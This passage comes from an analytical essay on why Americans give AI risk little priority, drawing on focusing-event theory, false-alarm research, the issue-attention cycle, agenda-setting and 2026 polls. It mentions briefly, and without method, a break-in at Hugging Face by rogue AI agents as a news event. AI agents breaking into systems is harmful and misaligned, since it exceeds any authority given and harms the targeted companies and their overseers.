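
### An event that did take over

Covid-19 is an example of a large effect, but it fits the theory poorly. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland himself, found that the pandemic did not meet most of the conditions in his definition. It wasn't sudden like an earthquake, because Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019 and the first American case came three weeks later. It spread across the world instead of striking one place. American health officials were preparing for it in early January 2020, before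 widespread news coverage began in February and March.

| Condition | Covid-19 | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | No | Yes, for the public |
| Rare | Yes | Yes, so far |
| Harmful or revealing harm | Yes, on a vast scale | Little harm, but a sign of more |
| Concentrated | No | Yes, on AI developers |
| Known to all at once | No | Roughly |

The pandemic took over the agenda anyway. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the *New York Times* and in the *Congressional Record*, which records what members of Congress say on the floor, in each quarter from 1995 to the summer of 2020. They estimated that each additional 1.7 million Covid cases worldwide went with nearly 70% more entries in the *Record* and over 300% more stories in the newspaper. The estimates rest on only nine months of the pandemic, and they measure what journalists and politicians talked about,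 not what voters cared about most. But the public was clearly paying attention in the spring of 2020.

The two cases suggest that, for the general public, suddenness and a clear location matter little compared with harm that people can feel, though two cases can't settle which of Birkland's conditions matters most. In the spring of 2020, a receptionist like Denise could have found her surgery closed, her children at home and her mother in danger. In July 2026, she might have heard on the radio that some AI agents had broken into a company she didn't know, and then driven to work as usual. In Wlezien's formula, the pandemic widened the gap between what she wanted and what she had. The break-in may have raised her estimate of a future danger, but it didn't change the current gap.

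Officials seem to need a smaller crisis than the public does before they pay attention. In the same study, Congress's mentions of new diseases rose by about a third with every eight additional human cases of bird flu, a tiny number compared with Covid's millions. Those few cases mattered because experts could explain what they might lead to. That gives us reason to expect that an AI incident with few victims will influence legislators and regulators well before it affects Gallup's table, as California's lawsuit perhaps illustrates.

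A true AI disaster would presumably get the public's attention, but it is less certain that people would focus on the larger danger. Congress passed eleven laws in response to Covid between March and the early autumn of 2020, including a $2 trillion economic relief programme. DeLeo and colleagues found that Congress used these laws to deal with the damage as it happened, through money, testing and looser rules for existing programmes, and not to prevent another pandemic. By October 2026, according to Gallup, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named diseases as the country's most important problem, a smaller share than named technology.

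## Fatigue with technology stories and warnings

Some Americans presumably heard about the Hugging Face break-in and gave it little thought. People often attribute that reaction to fatigue, but the word covers several states of mind. Suppose a television in a waiting room reports that a researcher has quit an AI company because he thinks its work could kill everyone, and four patients look up, then go back to their phones. One heard ten years ago that he would soon never need to drive, and he assumes that companies are overselling AI too. Another remembers her neighbours filling their cellars with tinned food before the year 2000. A third has seen so much about AI this month that she no longer takes it in, and the fourth thinks the story is an advertisement.

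| Kind of fatigue | What the person thinks | What should follow if it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Hype fatigue (Carl) | AI can't do what its makers claim | Many people doubt AI's abilities, above all those who remember earlier disappointments |
| Warning fatigue (Joan) | This alarm will come to nothing, like earlier ones | Concern or action weakens after warnings that seemed false |
| Weariness with AI news (Beth) | Nothing in particular about the danger | People follow AI stories less as coverage grows, but stay as worried as before |
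| Suspicion of motives (Walt) | The company wants money or influence | People discount a company's warning more than the same warning from an outsider |

These people would also react differently to new evidence. A spectacular new AI product might change Carl's mind, but Walt would assume it was what the advertisement was selling.

### Technologies that disappointed

AI's history gives people reasons to discount it, and fatigue with hype can make them slow to notice when a technology works. Corvinus University, in Budapest, describes a recurring pattern of excitement and disappointment that researchers call AI "summers" and "winters". In the year before ChatGPT, three leading American newspapers mostly covered AI in a restrained, often sceptical tone and emphasised unfulfilled promises. Vicsek, one of the researchers who analysed the articles, said that generative AI was technologically mature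 well before 2022 but that the press paid it relatively little attention.

Self-driving cars are a more familiar disappointment. Morris (2026), in *VET*, notes that they have spread much more slowly than first predicted, although the technology exists and has a better safety record than human drivers. She attributes the delay to public distrust, regulation and infrastructure. Carl could fairly conclude that AI will also arrive late, but not that it will never arrive. Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, compares AI with the internet companies of the late 1990s, whose boom ended in a crash. This comparison also gives Carl little support, because the internet still transformed shopping, news and office work.

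Pollsters do not seem to have asked Americans directly whether the danger from AI is exaggerated, but some have asked similar questions. *AI Skepticism Outweighs Excitement in the U.S* (Richter, 2026) reports a Statista survey in which 28% weren't convinced that AI was as good as people say. When YouGov (2026) let people choose several words for their feelings about advances in AI, 38% chose "skeptical", fewer than chose "concerned" (47%) or "cautious" (54%). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity and 22% saw a very small risk or none.

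Carl therefore belongs to a sizeable minority. Some people who doubt AI's quality may still fear it, since a system that makes mistakes can be dangerous if someone puts it in charge of something important.

### False alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied warning fatigue in laboratory experiments published in 1984. Volunteers heard that they were about to receive an electric shock, and then the experimenter called it off. When the threat returned, they reacted with less fear. In one version, they heard three warnings, A, B and C, and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so as soon as Warning A began. Breznitz used this pattern in a further experiment to try to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective behaviour.

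In the laboratory, the same person gives every warning and the volunteer soon learns that the alarm was false. Tornado warnings are a more realistic test, and there are plenty of false ones. America's National Weather Service measures them with a simple ratio:

false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct warnings)

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of tornado warnings nationally over the previous five years were false alarms. If people stopped responding after repeated false alarms, as the villagers do in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, hardly anyone would still take shelter.

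For a long time, most research found that earlier false alarms made little or no difference to how people saw or responded to later warnings. Trainor and colleagues list studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes with this result. Then the economists Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They estimated 12% to 29% more deaths where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. This evidence is indirect, because casualty records don't show how people responded to the warnings. A 2015 study by Ripberger and others linked false alarms to lower trust in the Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker response, but the tornadoes people responded to were hypothetical.

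To measure real behaviour, Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of severe weather, asked what they had done after the warning, and compared the answers with the false alarm ratio in each person's county over three years. Each extra percentage point in the ratio lowered the log-odds of taking any protective action by 0.020. A ratio 10 points higher therefore multiplies the odds by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. If 60% of people act in one county, about 55% would act in an otherwise identical county with that higher ratio. The effect on taking shelter was larger. Trainor and colleagues thought this was the first direct quantitative evidence of the link, but urged caution until further research had confirmed it. The simple correlations in their data were all very weak.

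Their other results don't fit the fable. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. With other factors controlled, people in counties with more false alarms didn't think they had more of them, and people who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act. So false alarms seem to have affected how people responded to warnings, but not how common they said false alarms were. Perhaps people learn from experience without keeping count, or counties with more false alarms differ in some way that the researchers didn't measure.

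People also forgive some false alarms. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. Some false alarms leave people more afraid. In 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly announced an incoming missile. According to the University of California, Irvine, anxiety on Twitter rose 3.4% every 15 minutes until the all-clear came 38 minutes after the alert, and it persisted afterward.

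A tornado warning expires within the hour, but the 2023 statement on extinction gave no date, so nothing has yet shown it to be false. Warnings that give a date can look like false alarms even when their odds were right. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. If the true figure is only slightly above 10%, there is almost a 90% chance that humanity survives the decade and his warning looks like a false alarm, although his estimate was right. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that in November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave odds of perhaps 20% that problems with misaligned AI would stop people living normally within a year. If those odds are right, there is an 80% chance that people will be able to call his warning a false alarm by late 2027.

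### The millennium bug

Joan's example, the Y2K bug, is harder to classify. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power grids and hospitals could fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. By common estimates, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong when the date changed.

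The Y2K bug caused few serious problems, probably partly because the danger was never that large and partly because the repairs worked. Countries and small businesses that had done much less to prepare also had few problems, which is hard to explain if only the repairs had prevented disaster. But the less prepared countries often relied less on computers, and some of their software came from suppliers who had already fixed it. Governments may have overspent on the repairs, but programmers had found real faults, and some that they missed did harm. In northern England, a date error led a hospital computer to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

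Nobody can check what would have happened on 1 January 2000 without the software repairs, so people who remember the millennium bug as a hoax can go on believing that. Likewise, if AI safety rules worked, years would pass without a catastrophe, and many people would take that as proof that the rules had been unnecessary. It would be even harder to show that the precautions were needed for AI, because its risks lack the known date and known fix that the millennium bug had.

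Age provides a crude test of whether such memories matter, and it suggests that they don't strongly influence concern about AI. People aged 65 and over remember the millennium bug and more failed technologies than anyone else, yet they have been the most concerned group in every year of Pew's series. The changes since 2023 are more consistent with hype fatigue or warning fatigue. Concern has risen most among people under 30, who in Pew's 2026 survey were those who had been toddlers at most in 2000. It has fallen among people aged 50 to 64, who were starting their careers or well into them in 2000.

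### The issue-attention cycle

Public interest may also fade without any false alarm. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that it usually does, in an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** A bad situation exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than when people do notice.
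2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, or something else, suddenly make the public aware of the problem. People are alarmed, but also confident that society can solve it soon.
3. **Realising the cost.** People gradually see that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices, because many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Drivers, for example, dislike smog but want their cars.
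4. **Gradual decline.** Some people become discouraged, some suppress thoughts that feel threatening, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own stage of discovery.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue drifts into a long twilight with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes from the period of high interest live on, so it gets more attention on average than it did before its discovery.

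*Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of the essay, observes a similar pattern in Gallup's figures, where most issues apart from the economy have come and gone. Hogwood (1985) tested part of the theory on the American government and found that its organisational activity in a policy area peaked during or immediately after the height of public concern. But Nisbet (2006) noted that researchers had done little to test the social mechanisms behind such cycles.

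AI since 2022 has followed only part of this path. The discovery came when ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage jumped at that point, in step with Google searches. At Forbes, which had covered AI more than the other outlets before the launch, coverage grew more than sixfold. Public concern then rose by 14 points in Pew's next survey. The euphoria is much harder to find. Quinnipiac University (2026) reports that 74% of adults in March 2026 thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. People who expected a quick solution would presumably be less dissatisfied.

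Concern about AI hasn't declined either. It has held steady since 2023 in Pew's surveys and has risen in several others. When Gallup asks about the most important problem, too few people have ever named AI for the number to fall much. By that measure, AI still seems to be in the pre-problem stage, when experts are alarmed but the public pays little attention. However, Downs expected the worst conditions to come early, and the warnings about AI are mostly about future harm.

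Downs also said that problems tend to go through the cycle when most people don't suffer from them directly, when they arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when they aren't exciting or no longer are. AI probably meets the first two conditions but not the last. Companies release new models every few months, and dramatic events still occur, such as a break-in by rogue agents. If Downs was right, new events should keep people from getting bored with AI as they did with other issues.

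Coverage of AI seems to come in short cycles rather than one long one. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that the ten outlets that published most about AI increased their coverage at the same times, and that each surge had a single clear cause, such as a set of electoral court rules on AI. Only AI-generated fake images were debated fairly consistently. Readers who follow AI through such surges may forget about it in between, even if they never tire of it.

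Beth's weariness could still be common, given how much there is to read. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analysed 20,581 headlines about AI from August 2024 to July 2025, or about 56 a day. But pollsters do not seem to have asked whether people are tired of AI news specifically. Falling readership of AI stories wouldn't be enough to show that they are, because many people avoid news in general. The best evidence would be people who skipped AI stories but kept reading other news.

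### Warnings as advertising

Walt's suspicion has scholarly precedent. In 2021, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product and recasts them as dangers. On this view, a critic who warns that a chatbot will soon outwit all of humanity is repeating the company's sales pitch. The technology critic Paris Marx goes further and, according to Wennerberg, has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" meant to hype AI products and play down more ordinary harms.

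*AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) calls the extinction claim "completely unsubstantiated" and says that obsession with it distracts from America's broken regulators. Bode accuses Sam Altman and Elon Musk of exploiting the fear when they backed a slowdown. His case is weak where it treats the warning largely as a claim that software is about to become conscious. The usual argument, as Morris summarises it, is about systems that pursue their own goals and that people can't control, which doesn't require consciousness.

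In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) thinks that many people who give apocalyptic warnings about AI believe them, including Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September. But he argues that the warnings can still help sell AI, because a product that could wipe out civilisation must be powerful. He adds that they may hide present dangers such as fraud and deepfakes, whether or not anyone intends them to.

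AI companies' fundraising gives some support to the suspicion that their warnings are self-serving. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who called the chief executives' warnings "part fundraising". In February, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The same article notes that the executives may be honest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that when they say future AI could be catastrophic, people ask why they are racing to build it, and critics see hypocrisy or fear-based marketing.

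The main reply to the suspicion that these warnings are marketing is that many come from people with nothing to sell. Coxon gave up his job, Geoffrey Hinton issued his best-known warnings after he left Google, and Yoshua Bengio is a university professor. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed a public statement about losing control of the product, which a marketing department would have little reason to want.

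This reply works against a claim about motives, but less well against Vinsel or Ball, who argue about effects, because a sincere warning from an outsider can make a product sound just as powerful. But their argument gives no reason to think a warning is false. Doctors' warnings about a disease can be accurate even when drug companies benefit from them.

Suspicion can also become impossible to refute. A skeptic can call a company hypocritical for warning about AI while it keeps building it, and can accuse its chief executive of exploiting fear if he calls for a slowdown or of hiding the danger if he says nothing. Walt would do better to ask which speakers give something up when they warn, for example by resigning or by supporting a rule that would reduce their company's sales.

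Another reason for disbelief, Wennerberg suggests, is that the warnings sound too calm. He thinks safety researchers are sincere, but says that Hubinger presented the possible end of humanity like "a fun little factoid" and that Shlegeris hid it among dry qualifications. Most people would be frantic if they believed such things. Wennerberg writes that members of the protest group Stop AI, who have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, may seem mad, but nobody doubts that they mean it. If he is right, the careful tone that makes researchers credible to colleagues also makes the public less likely to believe them.

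Landymore reports that 26% of adults in the Politico poll thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. Even if that opinion completely stopped people from making AI a priority, it could explain very little of the low attention to AI. Suppose that all of the 1% who named technology to Gallup came from the other 74%. If the suspicious 26% began to answer like everyone else, the share would rise to about 1.4% (1 ÷ 0.74), which Gallup would still report as 1%.

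### Distrust of reassurance

Americans distrust the AI industry, but this distrust is clearest in polls when leaders say things will be fine. On 10 March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 2,716 people how much they trusted two statements by leaders in government and the technology industry.

| What the leaders say | Trust | Distrust | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will create economic productivity that benefits everyone | 36% | 56% | 8% |
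| AI will not cause widespread job losses | 26% | 67% | 7% |

Someone who distrusts a promise that AI won't destroy jobs probably expects it to destroy some, and is more worried as a result. These figures therefore aren't evidence of general disbelief. Blue Rose didn't ask about warnings from the same leaders. The nearest comparison is the Politico question, where far fewer people called the warnings a stunt than distrusted the promise about jobs, though the wording and dates were different.

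Other polls suggest why reassurance does badly. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% the year before. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76% said that businesses weren't transparent enough about their use of AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI because the companies wanted to gain power and replace workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science or make tasks easier.

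Someone who sees the companies this way has little reason to relax when they offer reassurance. She may find their warnings more believable, because businesses don't usually call their own products dangerous. Or, like Walt, she may trust nothing they say. The polls suggest that Walt's view is less common.

### Concern that grew with the coverage

Americans' concern about AI has risen on several measures as stories and warnings have accumulated, whereas it should have fallen if people were simply getting tired of the subject. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* asked adults to call AI either a benefit or a risk in August 2023 and each January from 2024 to 2026. The share choosing "risk" grew among men and women, and among people with and without degrees. In September 2026, Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported a record level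 of anxiety, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found rising concern.

This is strong evidence against the idea that hype fatigue or warning fatigue has spread across the whole public. It is weaker evidence against fatigue among some people, since growing alarm in one group can hide boredom in another, as the opposite trends among Pew's age groups show. It also doesn't rule out Beth's weariness, because she can change the channel without being any less worried.

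Warning fatigue could also affect what people do without affecting what they tell pollsters. In the tornado study, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, yet they didn't report more false alarms. Similarly, people might keep saying they are concerned about AI but become slower to sign a petition or write to Congress after each warning. Surveys of concern wouldn't detect that, and nobody seems to have followed the same people through several rounds of AI warnings to see whether they respond less each time.

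Fatigue requires an earlier period of high attention, and measures of how much priority the public gives AI show no such period. If anything, AI has risen in importance in Blue Rose's ranking and Gallup's monthly table, whereas it should have fallen if the public were losing interest.

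## Competition from other news

AI may rank low among public concerns because people can attend to only a few problems at once, and in 2026 prices, the government and a war with Iran ranked higher. This explanation could hold even if nobody were tired of AI or unable to imagine the danger. It also fits Downs's account of the stages through which issues rise and fade. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) argued in *AIDS in the 1980s* that an issue moves through such stages, or stalls at one, depending on how it fares against other issues.

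AI can lose out to other issues when an editor chooses stories for the evening news, or when someone has a few seconds to name a problem. People might also have a limited capacity for worry, but that is a claim about feelings and needs separate evidence.

### Limited airtime and limited attention

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the founding study in 1972. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues, and measured how much coverage each issue got in the news media those voters used. The voters' priorities matched those of the coverage almost perfectly. This doesn't show whether the coverage shaped the voters' priorities or followed them, because editors also try to cover what their audience already cares about.

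Montgomery College's *Agenda Setting Theory* notes that the theory assumes most people learn about most issues only from the news media. The assumption is false for prices, which Denise sees every time she buys groceries, and only partly true for AI. She knows chatbots from using them, but she could hardly have learned about rogue agents or unreleased models except through the news.

In 1988 the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that every place where people discuss public problems has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can hold at once. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) reported that an American network's evening newscast had about 22 minutes without advertisements, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and that the front page of the *New York Times* usually had seven or eight. Cable channels had added many hours of news, but Zhu saw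 little evidence that they had increased the number of issues covered, and he thought the audience's capacity was even less likely to grow. When studies let people name as many important issues as they wanted, the average was four or five at most.

Hilgartner and Bosk also distinguished problems that affect a person directly from those she cares about out of "surplus compassion", which may run short once she has dealt with her own problems. An AI catastrophe doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it would affect Denise directly, but she doesn't have to deal with it now.

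Gallup's monthly polls include a clear example of one problem replacing another in the public's concerns. In early September 2001, 39% of Americans named an economic problem as the country's most important. In October, after the attacks of 11 September, only 20% did, even though the country was in a recession. By January the figure was back to 33%.

### Whether issues displace one another

Zhu wanted to test whether public attention is zero-sum, meaning that one issue can gain only if others lose. For an issue with a single rival, his model is

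change in P = (b × M × Q) − (c × N × P)

Here P is the share of the public concerned about the issue and Q is the share concerned about its rival. M and N are the amounts of coverage that the issue and its rival received in the previous period. The constants b and c measure how well the coverage wins people over. Zhu calls the first product "recruitment", because coverage of the issue attracts people who were concerned about the rival, and the second "defection", because coverage of the rival draws people away from the issue. With several rivals, the model adds up these products for all of them.

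The model implies that P stops changing when recruitment equals defection, which happens when

P ÷ Q = (b ÷ c) × (M ÷ N)

If stories about two issues are equally good at persuading people to put their issue first, each issue's share of public concern ends up equal to its share of coverage. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI gets 5% of all coverage, and treat every other issue as a single rival. AI's share of concern should then settle at 5%. If it stays at 1%, AI stories must be only about a fifth as persuasive as other stories. An issue can therefore lose because it gets little coverage or because its coverage persuades few people to put it first.

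Zhu tested the model on three issues that were prominent between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. He counted stories about them on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three networks' evening news, and compared the counts with national polls on the most important problem. Some issues competed with each other, but he also found one-way attraction, in which one issue gained from another, so attention was not strictly zero-sum.

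In an earlier version of the test, Zhu found that ignoring rival issues exaggerated the effect of an issue's own coverage by 30% to 78%. The competition came mostly from people's existing concern about the rivals, and much less from past coverage of them. If that is also true of AI, prices hold people's attention because people are already worried about them, and running fewer stories about inflation would do little to draw attention to AI.

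The data for these conclusions are thin. Zhu had only 16 polls and filled the gaps between them with straight lines to get 48 weekly figures, so most of his weekly measures of opinion are estimates. In a more recent study, *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, Jang and Park analysed Twitter, blogs and online news in South Korea from the four months after the 2014 *Sewol* ferry disaster, and found that media attention to some subjects displaced attention to others. Websites can always add more pages, so a shortage of airtime can't be the whole reason for displacement.

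### Disasters that happened during the Olympics

The best causal evidence that one story can crowd out another comes from foreign disasters. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. American networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm, and its victims got no relief from the United States government. About a year earlier, another storm in India had killed 250 people and affected 40,000. There was less other news then, and the networks covered the storm. Two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released relief money.

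Comparing two storms can't prove that coverage brings relief. Comparing many disasters doesn't necessarily prove it either, because the worst ones tend to get both more coverage and more relief. In their 2007 study *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg got around this problem by using the amount of other news, which affects how much coverage a disaster gets but has nothing to do with how much help its victims need.

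One study examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The main American networks covered about 10% of them, and the US government's disaster office sent relief to 19%. The study measured competing news by whether the Olympic Games took place in the days after a disaster, and by "news pressure", the number of minutes that a typical evening broadcast gave to its top three stories. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, news pressure reached 16 minutes and 30 seconds, which would leave less than six minutes of a 22-minute newscast for all other stories.

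Eisensee and Strömberg found that officials were less likely to declare a disaster during the Olympics, and whenever there was a lot of other news, even after allowing for how many people the disaster had killed or affected. The effect of coverage on relief can then be estimated with a simple division:

effect of coverage = fall in the chance of relief ÷ fall in the chance of coverage

As an invented example, if the Olympics lowered a disaster's chance of coverage by 10 percentage points and its chance of relief by 6 points, coverage would raise the chance of relief by 60 points. The study found a large effect, which applies to disasters whose coverage depends on what else is happening, not to enormous earthquakes that would make the news in any week.

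The division is valid only if the Olympics affect relief through the news and in no other way. The assumption would fail if, for example, an ambassador neglected his cables to watch the athletics. Eisensee and Strömberg considered news coverage the only plausible explanation for the Olympics' effect on relief. They did not use elections as competing news because elections affect politics directly.

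The kind of disaster also affected coverage. A drought had to kill 40,000 people for every person killed by a volcano to have the same chance of being covered. That is discouraging for anyone worried about a danger that builds up slowly, as much of the danger from AI does.

But the study measured what television covered and what officials did, not what the public cared about. It also found that competition from other news was unusually low in May and June and much higher in September and November. If that pattern still holds, the extinction statement of 30 May 2023 probably faced less competition than the warnings of September 2026. Other news may have reduced coverage of those later warnings, but it didn't keep AI out of the news, since several large news organisations commissioned polls about AI that month.

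### A limited supply of worry

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worrying, so more worry about one danger leaves less for others. The psychologist Elke Weber popularized the idea in a 2006 article on why global warming didn't frighten people, drawing on earlier work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. One piece of evidence is that farmers in Argentina became less worried about politics as they grew more worried about the climate, although the political risks had not changed.

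Covid-19 was a much larger test of whether worry is limited. If it is, a frightening pandemic should have made people less worried about climate change. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found that people discussed climate change less on Twitter as Covid cases increased. This seems to support the hypothesis, though tweets show what people are paying attention to, and people may be just as worried about subjects they have stopped mentioning. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the British public in April 2019 and June 2020 and found that concern about climate change had not fallen. A later study by Matthew Sisco, Weber herself and others found evidence of a finite pool of *attention* but not of worry.

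At first sight, Gallup's figures for 2026 look more favourable to the hypothesis. Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries* reports that average worry about 16 domestic issues was lower in March, as the war with Iran intensified, than a year earlier. According to Word & Brown's *Healthcare Tops U.S. Domestic Concerns as Overall Worry Declines, Gallup Finds* (2026), the average share of people who worried "a great deal" fell from 46% to 43%, the lowest since the start of the pandemic in 2020, when it was 38%. So domestic worry was unusually low at the beginning of both a pandemic and a war.

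However, party politics explains at least part of the drop in 2026. Republicans' average worry had fallen sharply by President Trump's second year, and they accounted for most of the decline in worry about crime and immigration. If the war had used up people's worry, worry about other issues should have fallen among supporters of both parties. Worry about the economy fell by nine points, but only back to its 2024 level, after rising at the start of Trump's term.

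Concern about AI didn't fall either. Pew's yearly measure had barely changed by June 2026, about four months into the war. Denise can apparently worry about Iran without worrying less about AI, though the war may have changed which worry she mentions first.

### Extinction against present harms

Critics have made a similar argument about topics within AI. When warnings of extinction became prominent in 2023, some said they were drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called the warnings a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problems regulation should solve. An editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of AI destroying humanity was getting in the way of effective rules on present harms.

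Limited attention isn't enough to support the critics' claim that one AI danger takes attention from another, because the attention might come from news about football or the royal family instead. Hearing about one danger from a technology could also make people more interested in its other dangers, as in the one-way attraction that Zhu found.

The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, published in April 2025. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part. Some saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more afraid of a catastrophe but didn't make them less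 concerned about present harms. Participants in general worried much more about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against a finite pool of worry within AI, at least shortly after someone reads a headline. It is weaker evidence about competition for news space, because a survey respondent can worry about bias and extinction at once, but an editor with one slot for an AI story has to choose between them.

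The policies of 2023 suggest that present harms from AI and catastrophic risks compete for attention when there isn't room to cover both. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, was long enough to deal with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the safety of the most powerful models. The British government's AI summit a few days later had only four roundtable discussions about risks, and three of them covered subjects related to catastrophe. Its organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

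If most members of the public pay attention to only one danger from AI, it is probably unemployment rather than catastrophe. People in the Zurich experiments were already more worried about present harms than about catastrophe, and messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

### The rivals in 2026

In Gallup's October poll, 26% of Americans named the government or poor leadership as the most important problem, 17% inflation, 15% the economy in general, 9% immigration and 4% the war in the Middle East. The answers add up to 137%, including 4% who had no opinion, so people with an opinion gave about 1.4 answers each. Government, inflation, the economy and immigration made up half of the answers they gave.

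With so few answers per person, AI could score close to zero even if every American ranked it third. It scores much higher when people can prioritize as many issues as they like.

AP-NORC's October poll also asked about priorities for the next Congress (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). About eight in ten registered voters gave high priority to lowering the cost of living, and seven in ten to ending the war. About four in ten gave high priority to new laws regulating AI, the same share as for investigating the Trump administration, and about three in ten to ending military aid to Israel.

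The cost of living falls from about 80% in AP-NORC's poll to 17% in Gallup's, roughly a fifth as much. AI falls from about 40% to 1%, a fortieth as much. The two questions differ in other ways, since one is about laws and the other about problems, but competition would produce this pattern because people who can give only a few answers drop the issues in the middle of their lists.

Other polls from the year rank the same subjects highest. In *Americans' economic frustrations to loom large in 2026 midterms* (2026), Ipsos asked registered voters to describe the most important factors in their vote. The economy and high prices came first with 54%, followed by immigration (28%) and Iran, Israel or foreign policy (20%). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities just before the election.

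Ipsos pollster Alec Tyson told The Verge in April that AI's position was low because "there's a certain amount of oxygen for the top issues." He said a new issue would need to be "a pretty acute or powerful concern" to break through, and he didn't yet see that happening with AI nationally (Feiner (2026), in *AI backlash is coming for elections*).

Some people also avoid the news. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, 40% of people across the countries surveyed said they sometimes or often did so, up from 29% in 2017. Many said the news put them in a bad mood or there was too much of it. News avoidance should reduce attention to AI more than attention to inflation, because people who never watch the news still notice higher petrol prices, but few of them will hear that a safety researcher has resigned.

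AI could also gain attention by becoming part of the issues that compete with it. Brad Carson, a former congressman who campaigns for AI safeguards, told Feiner that AI becomes very salient when pollsters mention it together with prices or jobs. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety non-profit, thought that job losses could become voters' top concern about AI as early as the summer. If they did, this had little effect on answers to the open question about the country's most important problem, for which 1% of Americans named unemployment in September, compared with 3% in June.

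### Quieter months

If other news were the main reason public attention to AI stays low, attention should rise when there is less other news. Gallup's monthly figures allow a rough test because the Iran war began partway through the year. According to FOX 13 News' *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is*, Gallup finished its February interviews on the 16th, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran on the 28th. The table shows Gallup's figures for February and later months.

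| Month in 2026 | War in the Middle East | Any economic problem | Computers and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | under 0.5% | 25% | under 0.5% |
| March | 5% | 32% | under 0.5% |
| April | 8% | 32% | 1% |
| May | 5% | 37% | under 0.5% |
| June | 4% | 36% | under 0.5% |
| July | 3% | 28% | under 0.5% |
| August | 5% | 38% | 1% |
| September | 7% | 31% | 1% |

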